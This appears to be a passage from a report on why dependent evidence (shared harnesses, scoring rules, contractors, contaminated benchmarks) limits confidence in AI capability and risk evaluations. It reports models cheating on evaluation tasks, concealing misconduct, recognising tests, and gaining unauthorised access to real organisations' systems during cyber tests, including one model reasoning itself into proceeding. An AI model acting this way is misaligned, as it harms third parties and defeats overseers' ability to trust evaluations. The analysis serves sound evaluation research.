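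Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Even for the kind of variety with the most exceptions, the combinations of inputs that fit the thesis outnumber the others by about three to one. Real cases may not be spread evenly over those combinations, so this ratio doesn't mean the thesis has a 75% chance of being right.

Assessors can improve on the rule by identifying the error most likely to have produced the first result, then looking for evidence that would differ from the first result if that error had occurred. For test A, the main worry is that the prompts and tools failed to bring out the model's abilities. A new test with different prompts and tools could reveal this even if the same developer ran it, whereas a fourth organisation using the same setup couldn't. The developer's interest might still affect both of its results, however.

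## How much several dependent pieces of evidence are worth together

A test with its own prompts and tools would add more to the invented entry than another test on the developer's setup, and a short calculation shows how much more. As before, a test can miss a real ability through bad luck or poor elicitation, but here the numbers are slightly different and there are no false alarms.

### Three tests with one elicitation

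Call the model capable if it could materially help untrained users, and incapable if it couldn't. The inputs are invented:

- Before any test, the model has a 50% chance of being capable.
- The developer's elicitation has an 80% chance of being adequate, whether or not the model is capable.
- With adequate elicitation, each test has a separate 10% chance of missing a capable model. With inadequate elicitation, every test misses it.
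- Every test of an incapable model reports no material help.

One test therefore misses a capable model with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

An incapable model always gets the result "no help", so the likelihood ratio of that result is 0.28. If *m* is the probability that a capable model would get all the results so far, then, starting from even odds,

P(incapable | results) = 1 / (1 + *m*)

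For A, B and C together, *m* depends on whether they use the same elicitation. If they do, a capable model gets past all three with probability 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 = 0.2008.

| "No help" results from | Probability of these results if the model is capable (*m*) | Probability that the model is incapable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 78.1% |
| A, B and C, treated as independent | 0.28³ ≈ 0.022 | 97.9% |
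| A, B and C, with shared elicitation | 0.2008 | 83.3% |
| Any number of tests with that elicitation | More than 0.2 | Below 83.4% |
| A, B, C and a fourth test with separate elicitation | 0.2008 × 0.28 ≈ 0.056 | 94.7% |

Assessors who treated the three tests as independent would estimate a 2.1% chance that the model is capable. The correct figure is 16.7%, almost eight times as high.

Adding B and C to A lowers the chance that a capable model passes by luck from 8% to 0.08%, but the chance of inadequate elicitation remains 20%.

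The results also make inadequate elicitation more probable. Inadequate elicitation always produces "no help", whereas adequate elicitation produces it only if the model is incapable or a capable model fails by chance. After three such results, the probability that the elicitation was inadequate has risen from 20% to 33%. If it was inadequate, the tests give no information about the model's capability, so the chance that the model is incapable is still 50%. If it was adequate, which has a probability of 67%, the model is almost certainly incapable. Together, these cases give an overall probability of 83.3% that the model is incapable.

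The fourth test raises the probability by 11 percentage points, about twice as much as B and C together. It can do this because its result is uncertain. After A, B and C, it has a 12% chance of finding the ability, compared with 0.06% for a fourth test on the old setup.

The 94.7% assumes that the two elicitations fail independently. It may be too high, because some abilities are hard for anyone to bring out. If each elicitation still has a 20% chance of being inadequate, but that chance rises to 50% when the other is inadequate, the fourth test raises the probability to only 90.1%.

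Assessors could also improve the original elicitation, or check it more thoroughly. If this raised the chance that it is adequate from 80% to 95%, a single test would give 87.3%, more than any number of tests could give at 80%.

### The cap from a doubtful assumption

The ceiling of 83.3% is an example of a general limit. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) illustrates the limit with software that protects a hazardous plant. The claim is that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it). Testers simulate 4,603 demands and see no failures. Software that failed on average once in 1,000 demands would pass this test only 1% of the time, so the testers take the result as 99% confidence in the claim, or a doubt of 0.01.

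This confidence depends on the assumption that the simulated demands are statistically independent and representative of real ones. Suppose the testers are 99% confident in the assumption and, to be cautious, treat the claim as false if the assumption is false. Then

doubt = 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

A 1% doubt about the assumption has doubled the doubt about the claim. If the testers ran twice as many demands without a failure, the doubt from the test would shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the total would fall only to 0.0101, and no number of further tests of the same kind could bring it below 0.01.

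These figures are upper limits on the doubt because of the cautious step. The software might be reliable even if the simulated demands were unrealistic, just as a model might be incapable even if the testers used poor prompts.

Bloomfield and Littlewood interpret the use of several argument legs as an attempt to exceed this cap. The safety case for the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for the software in its protection system. Whether a second leg helps depends mainly on the chance that both legs' assumptions are wrong. In the following example, each leg's evidence leaves a 10% doubt and its assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, so one leg gives 81% confidence.

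| Chance that both assumptions are wrong | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the figure for independent assumptions) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

These results assume that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so a second leg helps only when the first leg's assumption is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood derive several of these results from a special case in which the two legs' assumptions can't both be true. That case is impossible when each assumption has a 90% chance of being true, but the simpler condition used here, that a second sound leg adds no confidence, gives the same numbers. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, confidence in the claim would be 97.2% with independent assumptions.

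A second leg of a different type can help more. A mathematical proof that the software matches its specification leaves no doubt about the claim if the specification is right. If the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. Adding it to the statistical leg gives 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think they probably aren't, because engineers who find that their tests were unrealistic have reason to suspect that they also misunderstood the system when they wrote the specification.

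### The effective number of sources

The same limit applies to sources that estimate a quantity, such as the share of novices who would complete an attack with a model's help. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent sources would be as informative as a given number of dependent ones.

Suppose *n* sources each give an estimate. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the average estimate is

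σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *k* independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is positive, *k* never exceeds 1/ρ, however many sources the assessor adds.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
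| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Each source's error can be treated as the sum of a part that all the sources share and a part that belongs to that source alone. The correlation ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging cancels only the separate parts, so the shared part limits how much the sources can be worth together. Even a correlation of 0.1, which many assessors would dismiss as small, makes ten sources worth about five independent ones.

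The formula assumes that the sources' errors average zero, follow a joint normal distribution, and have equal variances and equal correlations, and that the assessor knows those variances and correlations. Few AI evaluations meet all of these conditions. If one source is much more precise than the others, a simple average isn't the best way to combine them, and if some pairs are closely related while others aren't, using a single value of ρ can be misleading. If the correlations are negative, the *n* sources are worth more than *n* independent ones, because their errors tend to cancel.

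Tests with yes-or-no results also break the assumption of normal errors. If the model in the invented entry is capable, the correlation between misses by any two of A, B and C is 0.64. Under the formula, the three tests are then worth 1.31 independent ones, and adding similar tests could raise that to at most 1.56. Comparing the logarithms of their likelihood ratios exactly gives 1.26 for the three tests, and the limit is also 1.26 to two decimal places. The formula correctly shows that three tests are worth little more than one, but it overstates what further tests could add.

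*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates the formula for expert judgement and collects correlations from real panels. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, they were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. The correlation between their errors could be lower, in which case the *Time* panel would be worth more than 1.6.

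Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlations come from. Experts agree more when their pieces of information are correlated with each other and when they give those pieces similar weights. They agree less when their judgements are noisy, so a panel with noisy judgements can look more independent than it is. For item G, the panel that read A to F, assessors would need to ask what each member knew besides those six items.

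### How rarely errors are independent

This would matter little if people who worked separately usually made different mistakes. Software engineers tested that assumption directly because they wanted to rely on it in N-version programming, where several teams write a program for the same task, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm as long as the other two give the right answer.

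For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of one program. Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level.

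Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers didn't copy from each other. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on a random 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But because both find the same inputs difficult, they fail together on 1% of the difficult inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times as often. Similarly, separate evaluators could all miss an unusual attack that is hard to elicit from a model.

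Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had tested and rejected one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Without independence, extra versions may still be useful, but anyone who multiplies their failure rates will overestimate the reliability of the combined system.

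A single experiment on one program can show that separate work isn't enough to establish independence, but not how dependent the errors of AI evaluators are. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite similar evidence from physics, in research on more than a century of measurements of constants such as the speed of light and the charge on the electron. Physicists around the world repeated and checked each other's work, yet were still overconfident about the accuracy of their values.

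Independence is even harder to prove when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

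### Rules for several argument legs

Assessors who can't show that several pieces of evidence are independent can still work out the range of confidence that the evidence might support. Each piece supports the whole claim, so the rules differ from those for chains of claims, where every added link lowers the total confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways in which the claim could be false, weighted by their probability. Each leg rules out some of them. If two legs each rule out 49%, their combined confidence depends on how much they overlap:

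- If both rule out the same possibilities, confidence is 49%.
- If they are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26, so confidence is 74%.
- If they rule out entirely different possibilities, confidence is 98%.

Two legs together give at least the confidence in the better leg and at most the sum of the two confidences, up to 100%. With three legs at 90%, 85% and 80%, complete overlap gives 90% and independence gives 99.7%. That leaves 10% doubt in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so assuming independence without support would make the doubt look over thirty times smaller. When the correlation is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the alternatives and investigating the correlation further if the difference matters.

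In this picture, 0% means that a leg has ruled nothing out, but Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend using P(C | E) as the confidence in a piece of evidence, and that number depends on the starting probability. If an assessor starts at 50% and either leg alone would lower that to 49%, each leg is slight evidence against the claim. If the legs are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios combine to give 48%, which is below the whole range from 49% to 98% that this picture allows. The problem is small when the legs are strong. From the same starting point, legs at 95% and 90% combine to 99.4% by likelihood ratios and 99.5% by Bloomfield and Rushby's rule.

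Their treatment of those two strong legs has a different flaw. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the legs are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose only 90% confidence in the side-claim that the legs are adequately diverse and independent, and multiply:

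0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.895

They say that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But 89.5% is below the 95% from testing alone, so by this calculation an engineer would do better to discard the second leg.

The multiplication gives no credit at all for the 10% of cases in which the legs are not independent. Yet even if the legs overlap completely, the testing still supports the claim at 95%, by Bloomfield and Rushby's own lower limit. Including those cases gives

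0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.991

Multiplying is reasonable for a side-claim that both legs need, such as the claim that the engineers examined the program that actually runs, because neither leg has any value if that claim is false. But the same multiplication also reduces the confidence from testing alone, to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and adding the second leg still helps.

### When good news lowers confidence

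Evidence can create doubts as well as remove them, whereas in Bloomfield and Rushby's account a leg can only remove them. Littlewood and Wright (2007) discovered this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, using a Bayesian network for software that should fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the software and see no failures, and in the verification leg they prove that it matches its specification.

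The verification leg depends on a specification that may be wrong, and the testing leg depends on a procedure for deciding whether each test has passed, which may also be wrong. These two faults tend to occur together because engineers derive the procedure from the specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that software always passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong procedure never reports a failure.

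With one set of inputs, verification and testing each left a doubt of 12% on their own, and together they left 4.5%. That is a substantial reduction, but multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. With different inputs, verification alone left 12%, testing alone left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%, so adding verification to testing helped very little.

The link between the two faults can greatly affect how much doubt remains. In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and both legs succeed. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the testing procedure is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong in that case.

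Littlewood and Wright also found inputs for which a second leg did harm, even though it supported the claim when taken alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Verification succeeds | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

Even with a correct specification, the assessor expects fewer than 1% of such programs to be free of faults, and a program with any fault almost never passes verification against a correct specification. The probability of a pass is therefore about 0.85% if the specification is correct, but a pass is certain if the specification is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds that the specification is wrong by more than a hundred.

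Verification is still worthwhile on its own, because it removes a 20% doubt that the program has ordinary faults and introduces a doubt of about 3% about the specification. But if the program has already been tested, the tests have removed nearly all of the doubt about ordinary faults, so verification mostly adds doubt about the specification. That also weakens the evidence from the tests, because if the specification is wrong, the procedure for judging the tests was probably wrong too.

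A single piece of favorable evidence can also lower confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the perfect record made it more likely that the test procedure was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that this happens often. They found the harmful cases by numerical search, and some of the inputs look unrealistic, such as near certainty at the outset that the specification is correct. Their pessimistic assumptions about wrong specifications and procedures probably exaggerate the effect. They found no case where adding successful tests to successful verification lowered confidence. Whether real experts' beliefs would produce such reversals is an open question.

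The mechanism is plausible for AI tests, though. Suppose a fourth team runs the invented model on the setup shared by A, B and C, and it fails every task, including simple ones that much older models complete. This is another finding of "no help", but it also suggests that the tools are broken. If the assessors therefore raise their initial probability that the elicitation was inadequate from 20% to 60%, the probability that the model is incapable falls from 83.3% to 62.5%, which is lower than it was after test A alone.

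## Evaluations that share prompts, tools, scoring or an evaluator

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on a well-known benchmark, largely because the test software kept erasing the model's memory. The organisers used the same software to test other developers' models, so it could have lowered those models' scores too.

### How a setup hides an ability

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Software called a harness shows the model the game and passes back its moves. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

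According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two features of the harness explain much of this. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

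OpenAI stands to benefit from the higher score, and it gives no score for either change alone. Its explanation is still plausible because its products use both settings and the benchmark's organisers later found a larger effect with a newer model.

Weak elicitation mostly leads evaluations to underestimate a model. Poor prompts or missing tools can stop a model from showing an ability, but they can't give it one it lacks. Several tests with the same weak elicitation will therefore all underestimate the model. In the invented entry, tools that erased the model's memory could make A, B and C all miss a real ability.

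For the same reason, assessors who want to know whether a model can do something shouldn't average its scores from different setups. If it honestly solves 13% of the problems with one setup and 38% with another, the second score is the better guide to its ability.

### One model on two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, each run at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

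| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best on each harness, but they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 percentage points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort.

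The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than 1 on the Provider Adapter. An assessor who had seen only the Standard results might overestimate how much limiting a model's reasoning effort would restrict what it can do.

People who compare models can easily miss a change of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a big improvement on Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for Sol isn't comparable with Astra's scores, because it comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from a different set.

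### Three scores from one set of runs

Results can also depend on scoring, even when the model, prompts and tools stay the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes people. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

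| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

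Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A different rule for scoring cheating could change that ranking, because models cheat at different rates. Evaluators who all use the same rule share its errors, which can make results too high or too low.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A risk entry that listed both OpenAI's scores and METR's conclusion as separate evidence would count those scores twice.

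### What outside evaluators take from the developer

OpenAI gave METR benchmark scores, access to the model before release, a view of its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and written answers to questions about risk. Outside evaluators can't easily avoid this dependence, since only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

Using the developer's tools also has an advantage, because the developer usually knows best how to get good results from its model. But its tools deserve more checking on a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score may delay a release, than on a puzzle benchmark, where a high score is good publicity.

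The terms of access can affect what readers learn. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had disclosed a similar arrangement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. A power to block reviews can have the same effect as publication bias in medicine, even if every published review is honest.

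METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic differ in how much they depend on the company's evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only that report can find weak reasoning in it but not problems it leaves out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

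For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's reviewers interviewed Anthropic employees and had about 11 weeks with internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have less evidence to judge the conclusions by than METR did.

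Reviewers can disagree with a developer even when they use its data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR made a separate judgement of what the data meant, but this couldn't reveal errors in the data unless the reviewers had another way to check the data.

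METR has a less direct financial connection to AI companies. According to Scripps News, it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to models and credits for using them. The field is also small. The policy paper by Mougan and colleagues has about 20 contributors, including staff of the European AI Office and one person who declares an equity interest in Irregular, a testing contractor. People who work together may share assumptions about what makes a good test, though such overlaps don't prove bias.

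### Four developers and one contractor

The evaluator Irregular tests models for several leading developers before release. In 2026, four of its clients disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Disclosure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with another case added later | Four, each with a different model |
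| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | August | One company |
| Google | September | Three systems |

All of Anthropic's cases took place in Irregular's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. SecurityWeek reports that the fourth case, from January 2026, had the same cause. OpenAI (2026) also blames a misconfigured environment, and says Irregular told it that other developers had related incidents in that environment.

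*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the four developers' cases reflect a problem with managing a supplier, because they came from one badly configured test environment. If the developers had lost control of their models separately, the news would have been about what models can do. The staggered disclosures made the cases look more separate than they were. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned by late July, but Google didn't confirm its cases until September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary.

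Irregular goes further in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributing the later disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and saying they are not materially separate incidents. In that scenario, the name of a fictional company happened to match a real internet domain. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The Record quotes Alan Woodward's objection to Irregular's account: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The Record also notes that Irregular examines only the case with the matching name. Irregular's description may fit the matching-name case across several developers, but it doesn't fit all of Anthropic's cases.

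The number of independent observations depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence from the disclosures |
|---|---|
| Irregular's tests had unintended internet access | Several reports of one underlying fault |
| Models may attack real systems that they take for part of a test | Models from four developers, but with the same contractor and similar instructions |
| Models stop when they realise that a target is real | Separate responses from several models, with mixed results |
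| Models can break out of a secure test environment | None, because the connection was already open |

For the third claim, treating everything as one incident would lose useful evidence. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. An internal research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion. Google says its model stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. The four Opus 4.7 runs deserve less weight than runs of four different models would, because they shared the same model, scenario and target.

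Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, but this is not a reliable rate. In most runs, a model may never have come across a real system that it could mistake for a target. The count was also incomplete. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff found these and the fourth case only while preparing material for METR.

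A better second observation comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers tied them all to "a few connected behaviors", so they don't count as 19 separate observations. But the institute designed the environment itself and allowed internet access on purpose, so its result could have occurred even if Irregular had configured every test correctly. It therefore adds more support for the claim that models sometimes act beyond a test's limits than another disclosure from Irregular's clients would.

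The two sets of cases are still not fully independent. Both include Mythos 5, and in both the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The instructions had a similar weakness. Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where its models could look, and the institute's prompts named off-limits systems but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. The two models in the institute's tests weren't fully separate either, since in one action Sol used something that another developer's agent had left in public.

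### Models that recognise a test

Some causes of error lie in the model, so using a different contractor wouldn't remove them. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could affect even the two dissimilar tests described earlier.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 test scenarios would be about 0.003%. If it recognises 95% of them, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of scenarios, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios is 61%. If it recognises all of them, no number of such tests will reveal the problem.

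METR reported substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. Such reports can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that catastrophic risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply and considered several of the report's subclaims weak without more analysis.

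A model that suspects it is in a simulation can behave worse or better than it otherwise would. In Irregular's tests, Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. In other tests, the same suspicion may make a model behave unusually well. Assessors therefore have to consider how the belief would affect the particular behaviour under test, rather than assume that every result is too favourable.

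METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported fairly open cheating and concealment by Sol, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if later models show much less misconduct, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Detected misconduct is evidence both that the model misbehaves and that the monitoring works. A lack of detected misconduct is good evidence that a model behaves well only if the monitoring would have caught misconduct.

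Evidence from ordinary use can help because it doesn't depend on a test that the model might recognise. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without the weeks of public deployment with no major incident. But people have to notice incidents before they can report them. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by its first three cases, the two it could reach had not detected anything. Its fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place before METR's review in March, but Anthropic found it only in August. That case occurred in a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public deployment, but it does show that a serious event can go unnoticed for months.

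### When a common setup is worth its cost

Developers can be compared consistently only if their models take the same test with the same tools. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as providing such a comparison.

A shared error can even improve a comparison, because part of it cancels when assessors subtract one score from another. If two models' scores have errors with the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, then

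variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

A shared setup can make a comparison between two models more precise, even though it makes several tests of one model less valuable. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the setups are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 14 points. If the models share a setup and the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.9, it is about 4.5 points. Each model's own score still has a standard error of 10 points.

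Comparing two models under the same setup works only if the setup affects both in much the same way. A harness that discards private reasoning may reduce performance more for a model whose developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends comparisons that use the settings in its own products. That is sensible for predicting how well those products will perform, but using different settings for each developer would make it harder to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools.

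A shared setup is most useful for ranking models or tracking progress over time. It can also support the limited safety claim that a new model is not much more capable than an older one. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, and it found that the new model was a low-risk incremental improvement, with an estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. An error that affected both models equally would have little effect on the comparison, but it could undermine the earlier risk judgement, on which the conclusion also depends.

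Lost independence usually matters more for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the shared error doesn't cancel as it does when two models are compared on the same setup. A test with separate elicitation can then add more evidence than several repeats, as the earlier calculation showed. In the invented entry, A, B and C may be good evidence that the model is no more capable than its predecessor, if testers ran both on the same setup, but they are weaker evidence that it can't help untrained users.

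Assessors may not be able to afford a separate setup for every model. Mougan and colleagues propose starting with cheap, simple tests and moving to more realistic ones, with longer runs or more tools, if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. This works if an early failure is informative, as it is with HonestCyberEval because it makes the task easier. But a simple harness can also make a task harder, as the one that erased GPT-5.6 Sol's memory did. Before stopping because of an early failure, assessors should at least check that the harness preserves what the model needs to complete the task.

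## Contaminated and overlapping benchmarks

A poor harness can hide a model's ability. Benchmarks can also overstate ability, because a model whose training data included the problems or their solutions can answer partly from memory. Researchers call this contamination. If two benchmarks take their problems from the same public material, contamination can raise both scores.

### How test items reach a model

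Many benchmarks are built from material that was already public. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of AI coding after its release in 2024, takes its 500 problems from bugs in 12 open-source software projects. The bug reports, fixes and release notes are online, and many AI developers train on those projects' code.

Test items also spread after publication. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists web pages that quote benchmark questions, artificial training data built from them, and public datasets that include test questions. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of new benchmarks quickly appear in code repositories, forums and derived datasets. A benchmark with restricted access can still leak indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output.

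Training data can contaminate a benchmark without containing exact copies of its items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or supply the insight needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in the coding benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in another, MBPP. They also trained models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark, roughly the natural rate they had estimated. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on the benchmark's other questions. The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so the models seem to have learned one test's type of question instead of a broader skill. However, the related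 benchmarks were imperfect comparisons, and Olmo 3 scored near chance on one of them.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) notes that developers use benchmark scores to monitor training and to choose which version of a model to keep. The chosen version may have scored higher partly because of luck or peculiarities of the test.

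### Two high scores with one explanation

In the invented entry, benchmarks D and E take their problems from the same repositories. A model that memorised the published solutions could do well on both without being able to solve new problems. The following inputs are also invented:

- Before either test, the model has a 50% chance of being skilled, meaning that it can solve security problems it hasn't seen.
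- Whether or not it is skilled, there is a 40% chance that it memorised the repositories' solutions.
- A skilled model always scores high, and so does a model that memorised the solutions.
- An unskilled model without the solutions has a separate 10% chance of a high score on each benchmark.

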